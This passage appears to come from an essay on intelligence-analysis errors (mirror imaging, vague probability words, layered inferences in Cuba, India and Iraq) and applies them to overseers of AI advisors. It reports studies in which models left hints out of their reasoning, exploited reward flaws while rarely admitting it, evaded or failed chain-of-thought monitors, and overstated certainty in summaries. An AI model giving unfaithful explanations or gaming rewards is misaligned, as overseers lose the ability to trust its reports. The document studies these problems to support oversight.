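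Mixing strong and weak models makes the panel more independent, because the two kinds share few errors. As the table shows, adding five small open models to six frontier models doubled the effective number and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three frontier models from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3%. On a second set of pairs, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was more accurate, by 71.3% to 68.0%. Whether weaker models help therefore depends on the task, and the overseer needs checked examples to find out.

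Hossain and colleagues recommend using a set of checked examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. More complex ways of combining the judges' votes help less. When Hossain's team let a program use 100 checked examples to choose a voting rule for each of eight outside datasets, it chose a plain majority every time. Kohli's best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and a panel of independent judges. But checked examples are scarcest where overseers need advice most, such as on whether a new model would behave badly in a situation that hasn't arisen yet.

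People tend to trust agreement more than they should. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants relied more on AI advice when its parts agreed, even though agreement did not predict whether the advice was correct. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who saw panels of three or five AI advisors changed their answers more often when the panel was unanimous. Following the consensus improved accuracy on two of the study's tasks, so the habit can be reasonable. It becomes dangerous when the advisors share an error and the person sees only that they agree.

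Varying the evidence is a more promising remedy. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that agents that share a model family, a collection of documents or a tool may supply far less independent information than one would expect from the number of their messages. Five different models that summarize the same log of an AI system's actions will all miss whatever the log omits. An overseer would learn more from one model that reads the log and another that examines the files the system changed.

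The overseer also needs to know where each claim started. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a procedure in which a model traces each cited source to its "evidence root" (the original interview, measurement or dataset) and groups sources that share a root. Two articles based on one press release count once, while two reporters who each interviewed witnesses to the same event count twice. For the reports of mobile laboratories in Iraq, the procedure would have put almost 100 into one group and left three on their own, one of them from a known fabricator. It works only if the reports describe their origins in enough detail to be sorted. The CIA introduced fuller descriptions of its informants in September 2004, four months after it withdrew Curveball's reports.

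## Mirror imaging, or assuming that others think as we do

Mirror imaging is the assumption that another actor, such as a foreign leader, reasons and values things as the analyst would. Analysts can share this assumption without noticing it. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, a chapter on the psychology of the analyst's job, warns against filling gaps in knowledge by assuming that another country will act as Americans would in its place. In an interview with Defense Media Network, the scholar James Wirtz saw this fault in the American failure to foresee Pearl Harbor. Analysts knew that Japan wanted parts of Southeast Asia, but they thought it made no sense for Japan to attack the United States and bring it into the war.

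Mirror imaging fills a gap in knowledge about others with the assumption that they think as we do. It is easy to confuse with ignorance, which is only the gap, and which an analyst can admit to and leave open. It also differs from a fixed belief about an enemy, which usually comes from studying that enemy and can make the enemy seem nothing like oneself. Israel's "Concept" of 1973, that Egypt would not fight without long-range aircraft, was such a belief. Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts or feelings to something that isn't human. A foreign leader certainly has beliefs and motives, which the analyst may get wrong, but it is unclear how far such terms apply to a machine.

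The hardest distinction is between mirror imaging and a reasonable assumption that the other side is rational. Suppose that a leader is considering a gamble that brings a gain *G* if an opponent tolerates it and a loss *L* if the opponent does not. If *p* is the leader's estimate of the chance of toleration, the gamble is worth taking when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

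If the loss would be three times the gain, *p* has to exceed 75%. An analyst who puts the chance of toleration at 20% will expect the leader to hold back, while a leader who puts it at 80% will go ahead. Both have calculated correctly, but the analyst wrongly assumed that the leader shared their estimate of *p*. The analyst could make the same error about *G* or *L*.

Experts resent the charge of mirror imaging because they have often spent years learning how a particular government thinks. In the essay that Bruce reprinted, Davis accepts that this effort is usually good enough. But he argues that people want a coherent story, so experts fill the remaining gaps in their knowledge with whatever would make sense to someone with an American education.

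### Cuba, September 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its arms shipments to Cuba. In the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a special national estimate dated September 19, the American agencies judged that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They acknowledged that medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but they thought a submarine base was more likely and that either step would be incompatible with Soviet practice and policy. On October 14 an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites.

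Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He explained that the analysts had no direct evidence of missiles. The CIA's inspector general reviewed six months of reports from observers in Cuba, more than a thousand items, and found eight that could be related to strategic missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have made analysts stop and think, but none of those had arrived by September 19. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong.

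The analysts reasoned from what they knew. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises. Americans were outraged by a communist government in Cuba, and the analysts estimated that Moscow must know this. They concluded that Moscow would not run such a risk there. Kent explained the miss by saying that his office "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He even found some vindication in the outcome, because Washington reacted much as the analysts could have told Khrushchev it would, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles once he saw that reaction.

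Kent has a point, but an estimate should forecast what an opponent will do, even if it is unwise. Analysts who assume that an opponent won't make mistakes have to decide what counts as a mistake, and they will judge by their own standards. In *The Perils of Analysis*, a reply to Kent in the CIA's journal, Smith (2007) writes that the analysts imagined the Soviet leader as a Western rational actor who happened to speak Russian and who understood American public opinion. Smith found no sign in Kent's article that anyone had checked whether Moscow knew how angry Americans were. Checking might not have changed the forecast, but it could have led the analysts to state their assumption so that readers could question it.

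The agencies were largely right about Khrushchev's motive. According to the later history that Smith cites, he did fear an American invasion of Cuba and expected operational missiles to prevent one. Kent conceded that his office had not gone on to argue that Moscow might see long-range missiles as a stronger deterrent than the defensive weapons already arriving. Davis adds that the Soviet military wanted to reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons, and that Khrushchev thought refusing would endanger his hold on power more than ignoring American warnings would. Even afterwards, Kent struggled to reconstruct this reasoning. He speculated that Khrushchev had thought American resolve was weakening, but according to the history Smith cites, Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive.

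Most of the argument in the estimate rested on how the Soviet Union had behaved before, which is not mirror imaging. That was a sensible basis for a prediction, and it would have been right in most of the earlier crises. The mirror imaging was in one premise, that Moscow read the American mood as Americans did. The CIA's director, John McCone, expected the missiles and had told a group of senior officials so on August 10. He was right, but some participants later recalled that his arguments were unconvincing, and a lone correct dissent is weak evidence that the majority reasoned badly.

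Kent knew about the danger. He called seeing the world from the other person's point of view the first rule of the trade, and compared critics who recommended it to people who tell pastry cooks about flour. Smith concludes that knowing about a mental trap does little to help people avoid it.

### India, May 1998

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) came to power in India in March 1998 after campaigning on a promise to "induct" nuclear weapons. India tested several that May. American intelligence had given no warning, and the CIA's director, George Tenet, asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out why. "We did not get it right," Tenet (1998) admitted in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*.

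Jeremiah told reporters that intelligence officers and policymakers had expected the BJP "would behave as we behave". They assumed that politicians drop what they said in a campaign once they take office and see the size of the job, and that no government would give up the economic benefits it was sure to lose by testing. But the BJP was serious, and it had reason to act fast because its previous government had lasted 13 days and it now led a coalition of 14 parties.

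A week later Jaswant Singh, a senior Indian official, gave his government's reasons at the United Nations. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Deputy Chairman of India's Planning Commission* (1998) lists five: the declared nuclear powers had made their own weapons legitimate, the global nuclear order excluded India, the balance of power in Asia was shifting, missiles and nuclear technology were spreading in the region, and India's neighbors had nuclear weapons. A justification given afterward may leave out domestic politics, but none of these reasons concerns trade or aid, which Americans had expected to decide the matter.

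Mirror imaging was one of several causes. Indian officials had said publicly that they would not test and would first set up a national security council, and few people in the Indian government knew otherwise. India had also learned from an American protest over test preparations in 1995 and 1996 which signs American analysts looked for in satellite images. The United States had one analyst regularly assigned to this work. When Jeremiah later assigned ten analysts to it for five days, they could piece together signs that something might be going on, but similar activity had come and gone for years. Jeremiah said the outcome was about equally an American failure and an Indian success.

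A forecaster who looked only at the record would also have bet against a test in any given month, because India had tested only once, in 1974, and not in the 24 years since. But the election was new evidence about India itself, and it suggested that a test was more likely. Jeremiah's account suggests that analysts set this evidence aside because they were reasoning from Western politics. This is the clearest example of mirror imaging among the three cases.

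*U.S. Respect Only a Nuke or Two Away*, a Los Angeles Times column of the time, offers a less flattering explanation: official Washington had for decades disdained India as a country it need not take seriously. Disdain would also have led analysts to discount the BJP's promise, even if they did not think Indian politicians resembled American ones. Jeremiah's remedies, which included outside experts and people who had lived in India, would help with either fault, but they may not last. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* describes the official explanations for missing the tests of 1974 and 1998 as "strikingly similar". Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, called the discounting of seemingly irrational moves by other countries a persistent problem.

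### Iraq, and a motive that investigators invented

Saddam Hussein destroyed his remaining chemical and biological weapons after the 1991 Gulf War but kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed it. The presidential commission on the Iraq failure found that weapons analysts had never considered whether his political situation might have led him to do this. The commission doubted that considering this would have changed their minds, because even the specialists on Iraqi politics didn't think it possible. But it might have led them to question their weak evidence harder.

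They inferred instead that a man who hides something must have something to hide. The strength of that inference depends on how an innocent man would behave. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a leader with weapons would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time. If a leader without weapons would do so only 10% of the time, obstruction is nine times as likely from a leader with weapons, and an analyst who started at even odds should become 90% confident that the weapons exist. If a leader without weapons would obstruct inspectors 80% of the time, the analyst should be only 53% confident. An analyst is tempted to estimate the rate for a leader without weapons by introspection, thinking "I would open the doors if I had nothing to hide."

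For years the accepted explanation was that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still be armed, a strategy that one of his generals called "deterrence by doubt". Davis repeats a version of this explanation. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023) reports that scholars have since searched millions of pages of captured Iraqi records and found no evidence of such a strategy. The general later withdrew the phrase and attributed it to Western media reports. Saddam told his own leadership in a closed meeting in the late 1990s that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw".

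The records support more mundane motives. Saddam had given the job of hiding weapons to the Special Security Organization, the agency that protected him from coups. To account fully for the old deception, he would have had to open that agency to inspectors, and American intelligence, which wanted him overthrown, had penetrated the inspections. Iraq had also trapped itself, according to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020), because both further admissions and further denials made the lifting of sanctions unlikely. Saddam had trouble controlling his subordinates, which made the contradictions worse.

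Deterrence by doubt appealed to investigators perhaps because it explained everything at once. The CIA's *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999) warns that people overestimate how far other countries follow a coherent, coordinated plan. The investigators seem to have repeated the original error while looking for it.

Mirror imaging explains only part of the failure over Iraq. Saddam had lied to inspectors, and analysts who distrusted him were reasoning from what he had done rather than assuming he thought as they did. The larger fault was that their belief about him had become so fixed that they treated denials as further deception. Saddam also misread Washington, partly because, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was.

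### How AI advisors model other people

A language model learns from text in which some societies and some kinds of people appear far more often than others. When asked what an unfamiliar actor will do, it may predict what is usual in that text. Because it has no country or career, it cannot project its own outlook in quite the sense that an analyst does, but the result would look like mirror imaging to a reader. The reader can detect it by changing the actor and checking whether the forecast changes too.

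Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, came close to running this test. They had 214 national security experts play teams of American decision-makers in a fictional crisis with China, and had OpenAI models simulate the same teams. Overall the models and the experts often agreed, but they differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' decisions did not change significantly when the researchers varied the simulated players' backgrounds and characters, even when they described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. When the models simulated the players' discussions, the players got along implausibly well.

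Kent described an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staff and recruited former communists for it. The members were soon producing flawless Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, but Kent wrote that no actual Soviet leader would have taken them seriously. A model that plays "a Soviet leader" may likewise portray a general type when the overseer needs to know about a particular leader.

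Newer models reason about their opponents in much more depth. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models anticipated one another's moves and tried to deceive one another. But none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing badly. Real leaders sometimes do, as Khrushchev did in October 1962. No people played the same games for comparison, and a model may play a leader differently from how it would predict one. Even so, an overseer who plans to use a model to predict leaders' decisions should first check that it can foresee a retreat.

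Models can also err in the opposite direction, by treating countries as too different. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. The models often recommended milder action when the country concerned was China or Russia than when it was the United States or Britain. This could reflect a real difference in the countries' positions, or a stereotype learned from the training text. Either way, it isn't mirror imaging, so reminding a model that other countries are different would not correct it.

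Tests suggest that language models default to Western values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five OpenAI models' answers to questions from an international values survey with the answers of people in 107 countries and territories. All five models' answers were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then asked the models to answer as a person from a given country would. For the newer models, this brought the answers closer to the real ones in 71% to 81% of the countries, but in the rest it did not help or made things worse.

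However, such surveys are unreliable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that a model's apparent culture could change with the format of the question, that its closeness to a country on some issues did not predict its closeness on others, and that instructions to adopt a country's perspective had erratic effects. A single label such as "Western" therefore describes a model less well than it seems to. An overseer also cannot count on a model to think like an Iranian official when told to.

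These models do contain far more knowledge of other cultures than most analysts have. They were trained on the newspapers, histories and party platforms of countries that an American agency may cover with one person. This could have been an advantage in the India case, where the decisive evidence was public but too few people were available to read it and take it seriously. Tao and colleagues improved the models' answers with a single instruction, which also suggests that much of the knowledge is in the models but isn't used by default.

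But Kent's office made its mistake in 1962 even though it employed people who had studied the Soviet leadership for years. They went wrong where their information ran out. A model's information has much the same gap, since what a closed government says in private seldom reaches the training text. The experiments so far support only the limited conclusion that models can describe many outlooks but don't reliably reason from them. None of these studies measured whether models forecast the decisions of foreign governments better or worse than country specialists do, which is what an overseer would most like to know. Testing models on past crises such as the Cuban one can't answer that question, because the training text already includes the outcomes.

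### An AI's explanation and a colleague's reasons

The overseer can also mirror-image the advisor. When a colleague explains how they reached a conclusion, the listener assumes that the explanation has some connection to the colleague's actual thinking. An AI advisor's explanations use the same language and are often better organized, so it is natural to read them the same way. An overseer who does this is both mirror imaging and anthropomorphizing, by assuming that the machine has reasons like a person's and that it has just given them.

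An experiment on simple addition shows how this can go wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of computations estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the one, add the tens. The model had not used that method. It had learned separately how to add and how people explain addition. The method it described is correct, so a reader who checked the explanation would have found nothing wrong with it.

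When an AI gives advice, its explanation may leave out the factor that decided its recommendation. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one option, and picked out the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The explanations that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

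The same researchers trained models on tasks with a built-in flaw that let them earn a high score for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, and in most of the tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their explanations. In those tasks, an overseer who relied on the explanations would have missed nearly all of the exploitation.

People misreport their reasons too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected experiments in which people confidently explained their choices but left out the influence the experimenters had planted. A colleague's account is therefore an imperfect standard. But people have long experience of how colleagues shade the truth, and they can also consider a colleague's record, interests and manner, whereas they can learn little about a model from those cues.

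Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. Hints like the professor's remark are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, made the hidden task hard enough that models needed to work through it in writing. The models then had great difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read the text, unless they had substantial help. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when the model could not have reached the answer without it. Fewer tasks will meet that condition as models learn to do more without writing the steps down.

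Changing one piece of evidence and asking again can test an advisor's explanation as well as its answer. Suppose an AI advisor recommends approving a new system and gives the system's low error rate as the reason. If the advisor still recommends approval when the overseer triples the reported error rate, but not when the overseer removes the developer's favorable summary, which the advisor never mentioned, then the recommendation depended on the summary rather than the stated reason. This test finds only the influences that someone thinks to vary. The 1962 analysts could likewise have listed their assumptions and still missed the one that failed, because nobody thought it needed listing.

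## Overstated certainty and the language of probability

An analyst who has questioned every assumption still has to tell the reader how sure the conclusion is. If the wording is vague, the author and the reader may attach different odds to the same sentence. The analyst may also show false confidence, stating a conclusion more firmly than the evidence allows. Or the analysis may suffer from layering, in which one judgment rests on another but ignores the doubt about it. These faults need different remedies. Defining "likely" does not help if the analyst uses it for an even chance, and a series of honest, precise judgments can still lead to a conclusion that is probably false.

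### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had approved the wording, what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked his colleagues on the board what odds they had had in mind. One had been thinking of about 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest of something in between.

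The board members had reviewed the text together and agreed on its wording, but they disagreed about its main point. Kent wondered whether they had only seemed to agree on earlier estimates too. No attack came in 1951, but this did not show whose odds were right, because all of them allowed for peace. A phrase that can mean anything from 20% to 80% is safe to write because no outcome can prove it wrong, but this also means that nobody can learn from the outcome.

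Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to assign numbers to the words for probability. They began with 11 expressions, but their evidence could not support such fine distinctions, so they settled for five bands between impossibility and certainty. They reserved "possible" for events that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct" before it.

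Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought this precision was bogus. He could not answer one of their arguments, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the author conveys it. Kent dropped the idea of printing his scale in every estimate. The CIA's editors later wrote, in a note to Kent's essay, that his efforts to quantify judgments "did not prevail".

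Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey from the same period in which people generally agreed on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents but often disagreed about other expressions. Analysts also often used words that gave no odds. Kesselman's *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (2008) examined 50 words in the key judgments from the 1950s to the 2000s. "Will" was by far the most common, with more than 700 uses. Some of these may have come with a "probably" or a "we estimate", so the count alone does not show how often analysts claimed to be certain.

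### The official scale

The American intelligence agencies now have an official scale for expressing probability. It is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), known to analysts as ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. The document offers two sets of terms for the same seven ranges of probability and strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets.

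| ODNI's terms | ODNI's range | Kent's nearest term | Kent's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | None | |
| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
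| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | None | |
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

Even official definitions change, as the two scales show. Kent listed "highly probable" as a synonym for "almost certain", while ODNI places it one step lower. An event with an 85% chance was "probable" for Kent and is "highly probable" for ODNI. "Possible" does not appear in ODNI's scale, yet people keep assigning it numbers. In a column in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, the writer gave ChatGPT a scale he or she had devised and asked how likely a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine was. ChatGPT answered "Possible (30–50%)". A reader trained on Kent's rules would have taken "possible" to mean that nobody could state any odds.

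A language model has learned from texts that follow each of these conventions and from many more that follow none. If an overseer wants "likely" to mean 55% to 80%, the instructions have to include that definition, and someone has to check whether the model follows it.

Readers may not follow the scale either. Budescu and colleagues tested a similar scale, used by the United Nations climate panel, on members of the public in 24 countries. Readers took the panel's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. They interpreted the terms more accurately when the numerical range appeared next to the word. Intelligence readers have more practice than the public and may do better, but adding numbers takes almost no effort. An AI advisor can write "likely (about 70%)" every time, so that readers don't have to remember a table.

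### Likelihood and analytic confidence

A percentage alone doesn't show how well supported it is. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) therefore separates the likelihood of an event from analytic confidence, which reflects the quantity and quality of the evidence, the soundness of the reasoning and the analyst's understanding of the topic.

Suppose one AI system failed 1 of 10 safety tests and another failed 100 of 1,000. The best simple estimate of the failure rate is 10% for both. If each system then fails 3 of its next 10 tests, the first estimate doubles to 20% (4 of 20), while the second rises only to 10.2% (103 of 1,010). The estimated likelihood of failure was the same before the extra tests, but an overseer had much better grounds for relying on the second estimate.

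ODNI forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. An analyst may write that an invasion is likely, then say in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgment is moderate. The rule followed complaints from senior readers. A 2019 National Intelligence University paper reported that the confusion persisted. Agencies had never agreed on the criteria for high, moderate and low confidence, and most intelligence products seemed to default to "moderate".

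Probability and confidence are not independent. NIU's paper calls it nonsensical to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then express low confidence in that judgment. An analyst with such weak evidence should not have written "almost certainly". A 50% estimate, however, can go with any level of confidence. An analyst can have high confidence in a 50% chance that a fair coin will land heads, but low confidence in a 50% chance that an untested machine will work.

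In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tested a more explicit system, which gave a percentage for the likelihood of a judgment and a letter for confidence in its sources. The agency discontinued the pilot, though later products still used some numbers. NIU's paper leaves open whether intelligence agencies should improve their confidence levels, replace them or leave them alone.

The most useful part of an AI advisor's confidence statement may be the reason for it. "Low confidence" could mean that the model found two conflicting documents, that it had only the developer's own tests to rely on, or that the question was ambiguous. An overseer would respond differently to each.

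### The Iraq estimate's "has"

The key judgments of the October 2002 estimate stated that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". Analysts believed this, but they had inferred it, and the Senate committee later concluded that the sentence overstated both what the agencies knew and what their analysts judged. Readers could not tell from the wording that this was an inference rather than a direct observation, such as the number of runways at an airfield that a spy plane had just photographed.

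The estimate stated that the agencies had less direct access to Iraq's nuclear program, and knew even less about its current state, than before the Gulf War. But this caveat appeared on page 13, after the text had said twice that Iraq was reconstituting the program and could have enough material for a weapon within several years. Most readers see only the key judgments, so the caveat could have little effect. The presidential commission on the failure also noted that the estimate used confidence levels without explaining them well.

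Analysts had also taken a nearly worst-case approach, because they knew that American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. That can be a sensible way to prepare soldiers. But the analysts did not disclose this approach in the estimate, so readers could easily mistake a deliberately pessimistic reading for a best guess. When the CIA wrote a paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, it explained that it had interpreted the evidence aggressively to find connections. The commission considered that disclosure the better practice.

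More caveats would not necessarily have helped. The commission accepted that too many caveats can make analysis equivocal, but insisted that equivocal evidence calls for an equivocal conclusion. A caveat that would change the reader's decision belongs in the sentence that states the conclusion.

### What an AI's reader takes away

AI advice can produce false confidence even when the model has a fair idea of its own reliability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it chose. For short trivia questions, they obtained a probability by having the model judge whether its own answer was true. They then showed people the answer and the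 model's explanation, without the probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than readers' confidence ratings did. When one right and one wrong answer were compared at random, the internal probability was higher for the right one about 75% of the time for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 78% for a version of GPT-4o. Readers' ratings were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

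The models' writing caused some of this gap. When Steyvers and colleagues had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", readers trusted the surer-sounding answers more. Longer explanations also raised trust, but they did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then worked out what would happen if readers saw only explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. The readers' ratings became more accurate on both measures. But their own answers to the questions did not improve, because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted.

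The participants were mostly laypeople, so an expert overseer might have done better, although participants who rated their own knowledge more highly did not. The models are also several generations old. Still, the experiment shows that a model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated, meaning that they match how often its answers are right, while people who read its prose are badly misled. An overseer who tested only the probabilities could easily miss this problem.

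Asking the model to state a number would close the gap only if the number were reliable. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites Harsha and colleagues, who found that models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of the quality of their explanations. It also cites Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which are the cases where overseers most need to know the probabilities.

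A model can give consistent probabilities that are inaccurate. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 predicted whether learners would complete each step of a problem correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, it overestimated their chances by an average of 0.325, and by 0.468 when it had more context. Its predictions had almost no relation to which learners succeeded, yet they correlated at about 0.77 with the predictions it made when the researchers repeated the test. An overseer who asked three times and got nearly the same number would have learned that the model was stable, but not whether it was accurate. Stronger models may do better, but the overseer has to compare their predictions with outcomes to find out.

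### Qualifications that disappear in summaries

AI advisors often summarize, and a summary can overstate certainty without adding a false fact. Suppose an advisor is summarizing a test report in which a monitoring system caught 90% of planted attacks in one simulated office. If the advisor writes "the monitoring system catches attacks," it leaves out the rate, the setting and the fact that the attacks were staged.

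Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured this kind of loss in 4,900 summaries by 10 models. They checked whether the summaries turned findings about particular patients into claims about patients in general, moved results from the past tense to the present, or turned descriptions into recommendations. One study reported that weekly doses of a diabetes drug improved young patients' blood sugar control over 26 weeks, compared with a placebo. A Llama model described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients.

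Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 contained broader conclusions than the original texts in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. In a separate test on 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by DeepSeek and several GPT-4 models as in summaries experts wrote for a medical journal's readers. Summaries by Claude models stayed closest to the originals and did not differ significantly from them.

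These figures are based on a strict standard that counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as a broader claim. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claims. Many of the changes were probably harmless, but someone who reads only the summary cannot tell which ones.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) directly measured whether models preserve stated certainty. They took 1,200 medical documents in which phrases such as "possible pneumonia" signal how strong the evidence is, and had three models summarize each document for another clinician or rewrite it for the patient. The models often left a finding out. When they kept it, they preserved its original level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. In 38% to 45% of cases they removed the qualifying phrase and presented the finding as definite, and they added doubt in only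 about 2%. About a third of the phrases in the documents were denials such as "no evidence of", so the figures cover more than lost doubt. The phrases were also labeled by a simple program, and people who checked a sample found the labels 82% accurate. Neither problem seems large enough to explain why the models removed doubt so much more often than they added it.

Du and colleagues asked one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the level of certainty, and it was correct 78% of the time. It often dropped hedges during other tasks, even though it could usually recognize them.

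Newer models still have the problem, though it is less uniform. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave models single sentences to paraphrase or rewrite and used another model to judge whether the new version sounded more or less certain. The five widely used models they tested changed the level of certainty in 30% to 49% of cases on average, and in up to 75% when rewriting a scientific finding as news. Most raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

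Larger models from three companies also often changed the certainty of findings when they rewrote them as news, but in different directions. Claude Opus 4.7 changed it in 56% of all cases and raised it in 32%. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed it in 70% and raised it in 50%. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46% but raised it in only 15%, so it lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. Applying the same correction for overconfidence to all three models would therefore have made GPT-5.4's rewrites worse.

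The judgments behind these percentages are somewhat subjective, since human raters agreed only weakly on which of two sentences sounded more certain. The judging model did match their average opinion better than a typical rater did. News stories that people wrote about the same findings differed from the original in certainty in 24% of cases, and the models changed the certainty about two to three times as often on this task. The comparison is rough because the journalists may have had other information.

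Asking models to be accurate does not reliably prevent overstatement. In Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. More specific instructions worked better. When Du and colleagues told models to keep uncertain statements uncertain, the share of findings that kept their original certainty rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, though the best result was only about 63%. Belem and colleagues found that a similar instruction reduced the average bias by nearly balancing increases and decreases in certainty, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty of the original.

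Adjusting technical settings is no more dependable. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions when they removed most of the randomness from the models' output, but Belem and colleagues found more distortion of certainty when they did the same. The two studies measured different faults, and a setting that reduces one may increase the other.

Checking the summary against its source is more promising, because the source shows how certain the summary should sound. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions for this kind of check, such as whether the summary drops a "may" or presents a preliminary finding as an established fact. A second model can ask these questions about every sentence of a summary, and an overseer can read the passages it flags. In 2002, such a check could have caught the places where the estimate's wording went beyond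 the analysts' judgments, but it would not have been enough, because the judgments themselves were also wrong.

Nobody has established why models drop qualifications. Several of these researchers suspect training on human preferences, because people tend to favor answers that sound decisive. Belem and colleagues tested whether models instead strengthen the claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful relationship. Training text may also contribute, since science journalism often drops the kind of hedges that radiologists are careful to keep.

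### Layering in the Iraq estimate

The October 2002 estimate put Iraq's stock of chemical weapons at up to 500 metric tons. Analysts had no direct evidence of such a stock and inferred it from gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old weapons and from its capacity to make new ones. The agencies acknowledged in the estimate that they had little specific information about the stockpile, but they did not explain that they had based the figure largely on gaps in the accounts.

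The 2002 US National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq stated that Iraq had made much of its chemical weapons stock within the past year. Satellite images from that spring showed activity at ammunition depots, which analysts interpreted as the movement of chemical weapons. They took the amount of activity to mean that Iraq had already distributed such weapons to its forces, and from this they inferred that the stock had grown. After the war, the agency responsible for satellite imagery concluded that the activity had nothing to do with chemical weapons, which removed the basis for both later inferences.

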